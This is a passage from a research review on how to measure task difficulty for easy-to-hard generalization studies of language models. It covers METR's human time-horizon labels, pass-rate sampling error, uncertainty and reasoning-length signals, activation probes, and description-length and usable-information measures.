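Discarding failed attempts makes the labels too short. If one person solves a task in an hour and three others give up after five hours, the label is one hour. The longest tasks are affected most, because often fewer than half of the attempts at them succeeded. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the contractors' own time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because so many people gave up early, but it indicates how many failures the labels leave out.

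One possible correction is to divide the time by the share of people who succeed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did this for OSWorld, a set of short tasks on a desktop computer. People had completed 72% of those tasks, so the correction made every label 38% longer.

The labels also depend on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers of one of METR's code repositories with contractors on a few real issues from it, and the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times longer. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so a study that separated easy from hard at 30 minutes could label it either way. The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This suggests that contractors' times are the better guide to difficulty for models, although the sample is small.

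Completion time can also overstate how much work a short task takes. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task labeled as ten minutes may therefore involve only three minutes of actual work.

Estimated times can be less accurate than measured ones. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues, which annotators sorted into four bands by how long they thought an engineer would need to fix each one. When METR's contractors tried four issues from the "under 15 minutes" band, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators assumed the engineer had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which explains some of the difference. Two issues from the one-to-four-hour band each took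 two to three hours, so the bands may mainly underestimate the time needed for easier issues.

### Where METR's tasks run out

*How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks with labels between one and four hours. The best models' horizons passed through that range during 2025. Solving one more of the 14 tasks raises the success rate on them by about seven percentage points.

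Running a model eight times on one task provides much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks, because repeated runs tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on the model and the task's length, all runs would succeed or all would fail in about 60% of model-task pairings. The actual figure was 83%.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. It added the warning in May 2026, together with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. To find the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, researchers need many tasks that are long enough for the model to fail, and strong models fail few of the current ones. Adding longer tasks is expensive because each human attempt takes days of skilled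 work, and realistic long projects often need a person to grade them.

### How well time predicts difficulty for models

On METR's tasks, human time predicts success rates well overall. In the original study, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates. But those tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. Most easy-to-hard studies cover much narrower ranges, which would weaken the correlation.

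METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian used the 228 tasks and 26 AI models to fit a flexible curve instead, which can only rise or stay level as human time increases. The more detailed of their two versions also allows each task's difficulty to lie above or below the curve, and similar tasks to deviate from it together.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both versions predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 scores. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

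How well completion time predicts difficulty depends on the spread around the curve as well as its shape. Nguyen and Fithian compare the variation in difficulty that time explains with the variation left over. Their standard is for the two to be equal, which means that time explains half of the variation and difficulty rises by 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of log time. Time met this standard comfortably across the whole suite but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks still varied in difficulty but their lengths gave little indication of which were harder. Splitting METR's tasks at ten minutes would therefore put many of those near the cutoff on the wrong side, judged by their difficulty for models. Comparing tasks under two minutes with tasks over 30 would separate easy from hard much better.

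Nobody has established why the curve flattens there. Time spent on instructions may be part of the reason, because it adds minutes that have little to do with difficulty. The flat stretch hardly affects METR's ranking of models. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their own model into minutes, they got almost exactly METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers may therefore track ability well even where they are doubtful as literal task lengths.

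### Predicting human time from model results

In *BRIDGE*, Liu and colleagues used the 2PL model to estimate each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared these difficulties with METR's time labels for the original 170 tasks. A straight-line fit between difficulty and the logarithm of time had an R² of 0.81, and a task one unit harder on their scale took people about 2.26 times as long. An R² this high is compatible with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, because that range covers only about four of the 17 doublings.

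If the line also holds for other tasks, researchers can estimate how long a task takes people without timing anyone. Liu and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the typical predicted time rose from each of the four time bands to the next. The predictions matched the bands better than estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which read the issues and gave times that were too similar to each other.
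- On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they compared their predictions with how long it took until someone first solved each challenge in a competition. For 92.3% of the challenges, the prediction was between half and twice the actual time. The R² was 0.45, so the predictions explained less than half of the variation.

The first test is weaker than it looks because the bands are estimates, and METR's contractors often took longer than the lowest band. In the second, Liu and colleagues left out every challenge that no model had solved, since IRT can't place such tasks reliably. This is statistically sensible but excludes the hardest problems, for which estimates of human time would be most useful to researchers studying oversight. First-solve times also come from the fastest competitor, while METR's labels reflect how long a typical successful person takes.

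### The same minutes in different domains

Human completion time can predict a model's success well within one kind of work but be misleading when applied to another. In 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks. The best models' horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, but were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. A computer-use task that takes a person ten minutes was therefore much harder for those models than a mathematics problem that takes equally long.

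Some of the time labels in this comparison are rough. For the MATH dataset, one METR researcher timed himself on practice questions. For the AIME, the researchers estimated how contestants should divide three hours among 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. Errors in these labels are probably too small to explain a 50-fold difference, but they could explain smaller differences between domains.

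METR also checked how steeply success declined with human completion time on each benchmark. If doubling the time raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for most models, the researchers considered time too weak a predictor to give a meaningful horizon. Success declined steeply on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, it declined steeply for the older GPT-4 Turbo but only slightly for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones. A measure that separates easy from hard questions for one generation of models may therefore not work for the next.

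More convenient substitutes for completion time can fail to predict how well models do. The length of a video had little effect on how well models answered questions about it, perhaps because a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video. People can also skip through a video, so its length isn't a good measure of how long they take to answer. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the higher-priced jobs.

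*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) assembled 108 office and everyday computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take people 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a task that takes longer.

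Time predicts success within this set, but success rates are far lower than on METR's software tasks. GPT-5, an older model than GPT-5.5, solves about half of the METR tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for AI models. The models could usually operate the programs, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user. Strict scoring also accounts for part of the gap. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

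The gap between domains can also close quickly. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* gives the original OSWorld as an example of work that is quick for people but hard for AI. Its tasks took people a median of 112 seconds, and the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%. Claude Opus 4.8 now scores 83.5% on a revised version. Since the human times haven't changed, the relation between human time and difficulty for models must have changed.

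### What time captures and what it misses

Completion time mainly measures the amount of work in a task, particularly work that must be done in sequence. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one in an hour. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. If longer tasks have more steps, the earlier step-counting formula would explain why success falls with length.

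But people also spend time on steps that a model can skip or do quickly. METR's contractors had to look up what some tools and statistical techniques were, while the models already knew. Finding a detail in a very long text could take a person days of reading, as Epoch AI notes, but a model can do it quickly. Such tasks have long human completion times but may be easy for a model.

Human completion time can understate how hard a task is for models when the task depends on perception, which people do with hardly any effort. According to METR, the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, yet clicking in the right place adds about a second to a person's time. Completion time can also understate difficulty when the person already knows the project. One repository issue required simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer less than five minutes,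 but the models failed it in every one of about 30 runs.

Completion time is also a poor measure of how much insight a task requires. Suppose one person in ten notices the trick to a puzzle and solves it in five minutes, while the other nine never solve it. Because METR's method discards failures, it labels the puzzle as five minutes, the same as a routine task that everyone finishes in that time. Time also understates the difficulty of tasks that require rare knowledge, such as interpreting a scan that a radiologist can read in seconds.

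To find out what besides length makes tasks hard, Kwa and colleagues scored METR's longer tasks on 16 features of "messy" real work, such as limited resources, an environment that changes during the task and mistakes that can't be undone. Among tasks of the same length, models' success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional feature. Kwa and colleagues chose features they expected to be hard for current models, so the effect may be smaller for models with different weaknesses.

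### Why studies rarely split training data by time

Most easy-to-hard studies need hundreds or thousands of items. Timing people on that many is expensive, while labeling problems by school grade or competition level costs nothing extra. METR collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours for its original 170 tasks. Timing four attempts at each of 1,000 half-hour problems would take about 2,000 hours of skilled work.

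METR's tasks are an impractical substitute because there are only 228, and METR keeps most of them private so that developers don't train on them. Each task comes with a program that scores the result, which is enough for testing, but fine-tuning on worked solutions also requires someone to supply the solutions. SWE-bench Verified is larger, but only three of its 500 issues are in the band above four hours, so a study would have to set a lower cutoff for "hard".

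Researchers could use the method of Liu and colleagues to assign completion times to existing datasets, but the method estimates difficulty from model results and then converts it into minutes. A split based on these times would therefore be the same as one based on the models' successes and failures, and would not provide independent evidence that people need longer for the hard items.

A cheaper approach would be to split the dataset by some other measure and then time people on a random sample of items. If the hard items take people several times as long as the easy ones, the split reflects a difference in human effort. Researchers should report how many people failed and how long the others took, because an item that nobody finishes has no completion time.

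## Pass rates, losses and reasoning length of a single model

Many studies measure difficulty from the behaviour of one model, often the one about to be trained. A language model can attempt a problem 50 times in minutes, while timing people takes thousands of hours.

| Signal | What it records | Needs reference answers? | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Share of repeated attempts that are correct | Yes | Many attempts |
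| Loss | How unlikely the model finds the correct answer | Yes | Access to the model's probabilities |
| Token entropy | How unsure the model is of each next token | No | Access to the model's probabilities |
| Answer entropy | How much the final answers vary between attempts | No | Several attempts and a way to match equivalent answers |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate of its chances | No | A prompt |
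| Reasoning length | Tokens the model writes before its answer | No | A model that reasons before answering |

An experimenter can use all six measures. If people can't label the problems, a developer has no reference answers and could use only the last four.

### Pass rates and their sampling error

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If its true pass rate is p, the standard error of an estimate from n attempts is:

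SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With eight attempts at a problem, the standard error of the measured pass rate is about 18 percentage points if the true rate is 50%. A model with a true rate of 31% fails all eight attempts about 5% of the time, so a result of 0 out of 8 rules out only rates above about 31% (a one-sided 95% bound).

| Attempts | Standard error at a true rate of 50% | Upper bound on the true rate after no successes |
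|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 45% |
| 8 | 18 points | 31% |
| 50 | 7 points | 6% |
| 128 | 4 points | 2% |

Each attempt at a problem costs money, so researchers often make only a few. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) made 50 attempts per problem with their smaller models but only five with the largest, GPT-OSS-20B.

Difficulty also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts with pass rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a problem with a pass rate of 1% has a pass@128 of 72%. *POPE* (2026), which trains models on hard problems, therefore calls a problem hard only if its pass@k stays near zero for large k, and tests values of k up to 128. It also lets each attempt run to 32,000 tokens, because cutting off long attempts would make some solvable problems look unsolvable.

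### Selecting on noisy pass rates

Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 10% on each of 500 problems and 50% on each of another 500. A researcher runs the model eight times on each problem and labels the ones it never solves "unsolvable". About 217 problems get this label, nearly all from the first group. If the researcher runs the model eight more times on each of these problems, it solves about 57% of them at least once, and its pass rate on them rises from zero to about 10%.

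The model hasn't changed, but was unlucky on those problems only in the first round, an effect called regression to the mean. If the researcher had trained the model between the two rounds, the training would seem to have taught it to solve 124 problems that had looked unsolvable. The easiest problems have the opposite bias and look harder in the second round.

The same mistake can distort SGR. Suppose the true accuracies on a hard set are 10% for the zero-shot model, 30% for the easy-trained model and 40% for the hard-trained model. SGR is then 20/30, or 67%. If the researcher chose the hard set because the zero-shot model failed every item, and reuses those attempts as the baseline, the baseline is 0% and SGR becomes 30/40, or 75%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the items with one set of attempts and measuring the zero-shot model's baseline with a fresh set.

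This selection effect matters for studies that report progress on problems a model previously couldn't solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes successful attempts more likely. When the model trained only on hard problems, its pass@128 rose steadily on problems that the base model couldn't solve. Selection alone could produce a jump when someone first resamples such problems, but not a rise that continues from one saved copy of the model to the next. The steady rise is therefore better evidence of learning than a single before-and-after comparison, though measuring the size of the gain still requires a fresh baseline.

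### Loss, entropy and confidence

The loss on an item is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It is 0.69 if P is 50% and 3.0 if P is 5%. Computing it takes one pass through the model and no random attempts, and it can separate two items that both scored 0 out of 8. But loss also depends on wording. A model that expects "0.5" gives a low probability to "1/2", and longer answers usually have higher losses because every extra token can only lower P. For a reasoning model, the probability of the answer also depends on the reasoning that comes before it. (Averaging the loss over models trained on different amounts of data gives a different measure, of how hard an item is to learn.)

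The signals that don't need reference answers measure uncertainty, which isn't the same as difficulty. A model can be sure of a wrong answer, or solve a problem that most other models get wrong. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, tested how closely the two agree. They gave eight models 500 problems from E2H-AMC and 500 from HARP, another collection of contest mathematics. They then compared each model's uncertainty on a problem with the share of the other models that got it wrong.

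One of their signals is answer instability. A program rewrites a problem in seven ways that keep its meaning, for example as a dialogue or in Chinese, and the model answers each version. Instability is the share of the 21 pairs of answers that disagree. On one HARP problem, Qwen3-8B answered E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer to the other two versions. Only four pairs agreed, so instability was 17/21, or 0.81. Qwen3-8B had solved the original version, but six of the eight models had failed it, so instability was a better sign of the problem's difficulty than Qwen3-8B's correct answer.

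Answer entropy measures how much a model's answers vary across repeated attempts at the original wording. If a share q of the attempts gives a particular answer, that answer contributes −q ln q, and the entropy is the sum of these contributions. Seven identical answers give an entropy of zero, while a split of four to three gives 0.68. Token entropy applies the same formula to the model's predicted probabilities for each next token and averages the results over the response.

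The table shows the average rank correlation of each signal with the other models' failure rate. The last two columns combine both datasets.

| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | Problems the model solved | Problems it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer instability | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Answer entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Solution length | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

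Asking models directly worked less well than checking whether their answers agreed. The correlations were 0.39 on E2H-AMC and 0.47 on HARP when models rated a problem's difficulty from 1 to 5, and 0.29 and 0.39 when they estimated their own chance of success. Token entropy did worst, perhaps because it includes uncertainty about phrasing and formatting as well as about the mathematics. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) also found case studies where token entropy did not follow the difficulty they read from the model's activations.

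Among the problems a model failed (last column), none of the four signals predicted well which were harder for other models. Part of the reason may be range restriction, since problems that one model fails tend to be hard for the others too. Still, the signals are weakest on the hard problems, which are the ones researchers most need to rank in easy-to-hard studies.

The failure rates are also imprecise. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the two groups' difficulty rankings typically correlated at 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP. Some of the disagreement between a signal and the failure rate on HARP therefore comes from imprecision in the failure rate. Outside mathematics, instability still correlated with difficulty, at 0.24 to 0.48 on tests of reading, deduction and general knowledge, while the correlation for token entropy sometimes had the wrong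 sign.

### Does reasoning length track difficulty?

Reasoning length is the easiest signal to collect from a model that reasons before answering, because the software already counts the tokens. Some evidence suggests that it increases with how difficult people find a problem. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a study by de Varda and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on problems that took people longer. The average correlation was 0.57 within a task and 0.97 between the averages of seven tasks. The second figure rests on only seven points, so it is less impressive than it looks.

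Hu and Wang then tested two GPT-OSS models on six tasks at low, medium and high effort settings. Correlations between reasoning length and human response times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and barely changed with the setting. This stability is weak evidence that the relation is robust, because the setting hardly changed the length of the reasoning on several tasks. Their arithmetic results are more convincing, because problems with an extra number, an extra digit or a carry produced longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons.

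Part of the correlation between reasoning length and human time could come from reading. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length correlated at 0.67 with the time people took. After the study controlled for question length, reasoning length was still clearly related to human time for GPT-OSS-120B. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) avoided the problem by using content moderation dilemmas of similar length. The dilemmas had no correct answers, and the study set their difficulty in advance.

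But a long response can also mean that the attempt has gone wrong. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed results on three sets of reasoning problems. On a set of visual puzzles, reasoning length correlated with the time people took at only 0.16 to 0.30, and models' failed attempts were typically about twice as long as their successful ones. Failed attempts were still longer when Wang compared different models on the same puzzle. However, the data contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so they can't show whether a given model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves it. People, by contrast, spent longer on successful attempts. On a set of relational problems, the result for models depended on the method of comparison, and each model made only five to eight errors.

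Reasoning length can also depend on how familiar a problem is to the model. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm. They measured each maze's difficulty exactly, by the number of operations A* needs to solve it. The length of the model's reasoning roughly matched the length of the A* record on new mazes from the same generator, but this relation disappeared on mazes from a very different generator. The model did worst on grids with no walls, where it solved 5 out of 100 and sometimes wrote up to its limit of 32,000 tokens.

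A small model trained only on mazes may behave differently from a large reasoning model, so the experiment can't show how large models reason. But it raises a problem for easy-to-hard studies. Their hard test items differ from the training items by design, so long reasoning on those items might reflect unfamiliarity as well as difficulty.

Reasoning length also stops tracking difficulty on the hardest problems. The models tested by Shojaee and colleagues wrote less as puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, so their longest responses were not on the hardest puzzles. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length affected accuracy mainly on questions the model solved some of the time. On the hardest questions, accuracy stayed low at every length.

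*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates necessary reasoning from padding by defining difficulty as the shortest reasoning with which the model gets the right answer. The method splits a response at the line breaks and finds the earliest point from which the model can answer correctly. Difficulty is zero if the model needs no reasoning. Anything the model writes after reaching a correct answer doesn't count, which removes Lee and colleagues' main objection to response length, that models such as DeepSeek-R1 often find the answer early and then keep exploring. However, the method requires reference answers, and on multiple-choice questions a lucky guess could make a hard problem look easy.

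### Reading difficulty from a model's activations

A model's internal activations may contain information about difficulty that its answers don't show. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted linear probes to 60 models to predict the difficulty labels in Easy2Hard-Bench. The probes used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

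The best probes reached a ρ of 0.88 on E2H-AMC, whose labels come from students' results, and 0.58 on E2H-GSM8K, whose labels come from language models' results. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent what people find hard better than what other models find hard. But the two sets contain different problems, and those in the AMC set span a much wider range of difficulty, which makes them easier to tell apart.

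The follow-up by Lugoloobi and colleagues removed this confound by predicting both kinds of difficulty on the same AMC problems. Probes scored 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own pass rate, so the gap remained. For GPT-OSS-20B, the pass-rate score fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort, which the team interprets as human and model difficulty diverging.

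Sampling error could explain some of that fall. The pass rates for GPT-OSS-20B come from five attempts, and a model with a true pass rate of 95% on a problem solves it all five times about 77% of the time. As the model improves, more problems tie at the top and the differences between their labels become mostly noise. The probes' high figures for human difficulty may also owe much to the topic or style of a particular contest, because a simple model that looked only at which words a problem contained reached 0.72 to 0.74.

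Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the probes while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on 8,890 MATH problems. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to 76.2%. Probes for human difficulty stayed as accurate or improved, while those for model-derived difficulty lost up to half their accuracy in the early and middle layers. Even after adjusting for training time, the researchers found that checkpoints with better human-difficulty probes tended to score higher on MATH500. Checkpoints with better probes for model-derived difficulty tended to score lower.

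They take this as evidence that human labels are the more stable guide and that model-derived labels go out of date as models improve. The second claim is plausible, since the GSM8K labels are based on the failures of older models. But the probe comparison again uses two different datasets, and the detailed results come from one small model and a single training run. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent models.

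### When the label depends on the model being studied

Using the pass rate of the model under study makes the easy/hard split partly circular. If "hard" means that the model fails, its poor zero-shot accuracy on hard items follows from the definition and isn't evidence about the items. Two models will also have different hard sets, so their results aren't directly comparable.

The difficulty labels also change during training. In Lugoloobi and Russell's run, accuracy peaked after 43 training steps, by which time the model could solve many problems that it had failed at the start. Those problems would still count as hard in a split based on the original pass rates. For research on oversight, the more serious objection is that a model's failures don't show whether people could label an item.

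The charge of circularity has a good answer when the purpose is to choose training data. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts, the chance of a mixed result is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, but 8% at a pass rate of 1%. The trainer therefore needs to know how hard the problem is for this model at this point in training, which a school grade or a student's solve rate doesn't measure.

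*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) selects problems on this basis. It first uses a comparable or slightly weaker model to discard the easy ones. The model in training then tries the rest several times, and the method drops problems that the model never solves or solves too often. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) attributes the benefit of hard training examples to the same mechanism, since they produce mixed results for longer.

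This reply doesn't apply to the test set, which has to stay the same for the zero-shot, easy-trained and hard-trained models. A study can keep the split fixed by measuring pass rates once, on either a separate model or the untrained one.

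## How hard an example is to learn: description length, usable information and training dynamics

A pass rate measures whether a model can solve an item now. Researchers can also measure how much training a model needs before it gets the item right, and the two measures can disagree sharply. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained classifiers to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of classifier to predict those tags. With activations from ELMo's lowest layer, the classifiers got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones, so by accuracy the random task was easier. But random tags follow no rule, so a classifier has to memorise them word by word, which takes many examples. By description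 length, which takes the number of examples needed into account, the random tags were about 75% harder.

### Description length

Description length is the number of bits one person needs to send a dataset's labels to another. Suppose Alice has the questions and the answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. If the model gives a label probability p, an efficient code can send that label in −log₂ p bits. That is 2 bits at a probability of 25%, 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%. The *online code* then works like this:

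1. Alice sends a first block of labels without using the model. With K answer options, each label costs log₂ K bits, or 2 bits if there are four options.
2. Alice and Bob each train their copy on that block. They follow the same procedure, so the copies stay identical.
3. Alice uses the model's predictions to send the next block, at −log₂ p bits per label.
4. Both train again on everything sent so far, and they repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

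If the first block contains t labels, the total is:

description length = t × log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

The sum is the area under a learning curve that plots the model's loss against the number of training examples. A model that learns the task early needs few bits for most of the labels. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applies this method to the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits. Sending the labels without a model takes about 199,000 bits, but sending them with a neural network trained on the labels already sent took only 4,100.

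Retraining after every label would take too much compute, so researchers send the labels in blocks and retrain after each block. Perez, Kiela and Cho (*Rissanen Data Analysis*, 2021) used nine blocks. The first had 64 labels, and each later block increased the total sent by the same factor. The result depends on the order of the examples, so they averaged over five random seeds.

Perez and colleagues used description length to test whether breaking questions into simpler ones helps models learn HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Earlier studies had measured accuracy after training on all the data and concluded that this helped little. Perez and colleagues found that marking the paragraphs that answered the simpler questions reduced the description length. The marking helped most at intermediate stages of learning and less once the model had seen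 enough data to manage without it.

### From a dataset to a single item

The online code sends each label only once, so the number of bits needed for a label depends on when Alice sends it. Researchers can instead measure an item's difficulty by keeping it out of training and checking how well models trained on different amounts of data predict its label.

| Training examples | Probability of the correct answer | Cost in bits |
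|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 340 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

This item costs about 5.6 bits in total, and the mean probability of the correct answer is 0.51.

Hase and colleagues used these five training sizes for their model-based measure, which they call minimum description length (MDL). They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Falcon-7b, Mistral-7b, Persimmon-8b and the first version of Llama-7b. For each item, they averaged the probability of the correct answer over the training sizes and then over the models. They set the easy and hard cutoffs at the 30th and 70th percentiles. The small models stand in for people who can't label problems that a stronger model might solve.

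The score that Hase and colleagues use is related to code length, but it averages the probabilities instead of adding up their logarithms, so the two measures can rank a pair of items in opposite orders. For example, an item whose correct answer has a probability of 0.5 at every training size has a mean probability of 0.50, which makes it slightly harder than the item in the table by their score. But its code length is 5.0 bits, which makes it easier by that measure. Logarithms also give much more weight to very low probabilities. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 adds a whole bit to the code length but hardly changes the mean.

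The two measures also weight the training sizes differently. Suppose Alice sends 1,800 labels in random order and retrains at the sizes in the table. She sends half of the labels using the model trained on 900 examples, so the item in the table takes 0.55 bits on average. Hase and colleagues weight every training size equally, which gives an average of 1.11 bits because a model trained on only five examples counts as much as one trained on 900.

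Hase and colleagues also have a prompting version that uses no training data. It records how much probability the small models give to the correct answer zero-shot, so it ranks items by something very close to ordinary loss and does not measure how quickly a model learns them. This was the only version available for MMLU and StrategyQA, because the others required setting aside 1,000 items for training and validation. GSM8K was large enough, but the team left description length out of its comparison of measures on that dataset because the small models' loss was extremely high. They note that description length is only valid with a reasonably good model of the data. If a model gives almost no probability to any correct answer, small differences between items may reflect the length or format of the answers. ARC is therefore the only one of the four datasets with a usable score based on increasing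 amounts of training.

### Usable information

Encrypting a question doesn't remove any information from it, since someone with the key can recover every word. It does make the information useless to a model without the key. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, therefore define difficulty by how much information a particular kind of model can use. (V stands for the family of models.)

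Their measure for a single item is *pointwise V-information* (PVI). To calculate it, a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model on questions and labels. A second copy trains on the same labels with a blank in place of each question, so it can learn only how common each label is. For an item that neither copy has seen:

PVI = log₂ p(label given the question) − log₂ p(label given a blank)

Suppose a question has four options that are equally common in the dataset. The copy trained on blanks gives each option a probability of 0.25, so the correct answer's negative log-probability is 2 bits. If the other copy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, the negative log-probability falls to 0.32 bits, and PVI is +1.68. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, the negative log-probability rises to 3.32 bits, and PVI is −1.32. A negative value means the model would have done better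 without reading the question.

When all options are equally common, a guess made without the input has the same loss for every item, so PVI ranks items exactly as the fine-tuned model's loss does. The two measures differ when some labels are rare. If 90% of the answers in a dataset are "yes", a model can give "yes" a probability of 0.9 without using the input. Those "yes" items would look easy by loss, but their PVI would be zero. PVI can also make an item look very easy when the model gets it wrong. If the input raises the probability of a correct "no" from 0.1 to 0.4, PVI is +2 bits, although the model still answers "yes".

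Ethayarajh and colleagues reject description length as a measure of dataset difficulty because it depends on the order in which the labels arrive. Averaging over several random orders reduces the problem, and Hase and colleagues avoid most of it by keeping the measured items out of training. But PVI uses models trained on the whole dataset, so it can't show which items a model would learn from little data.

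PVI scores are most reliable when models learn the task well. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the scores from four small models correlated at more than 0.80. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the difference to CoLA having less information that these models can use. In an easy-to-hard study, difficulty estimates might therefore be least stable for the datasets that models learn poorly.

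An item can also be easy because its wording gives the answer away. For SNLI pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, BERT extracted an average of 1.19 bits of usable information from both sentences and 0.57 bits from the second sentence alone. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires seeing both, so nearly half of the usable information came from a shortcut. A model trained on an easy set made up largely of such items may learn the shortcut and then fail on hard items where the shortcut doesn't work.

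### Confidence and variability during training

Researchers can also track how a model's predictions change during a single training run. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability a model gave each training item's label after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They call the mean of these probabilities *confidence* and their standard deviation *variability*. Plotting one against the other gives a map of the dataset with three regions. The example below shows three invented items with two answer options each.

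| Region | Probability of the label after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.80, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Hard to learn | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Confidence is similar to the score that Hase and colleagues use, because both average the probability of the correct answer. But Hase and colleagues test models on items the models haven't trained on, while a data map uses the training items, so a model can become confident about an item by memorising its label.

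The ambiguous item in the table also shows a *forgetting event* between epochs 2 and 3. A forgetting event occurs when a model gets an item right and then gets it wrong after a later epoch. The number of these events is another measure of difficulty, but an item the model never gets right has none, so it needs separate treatment.

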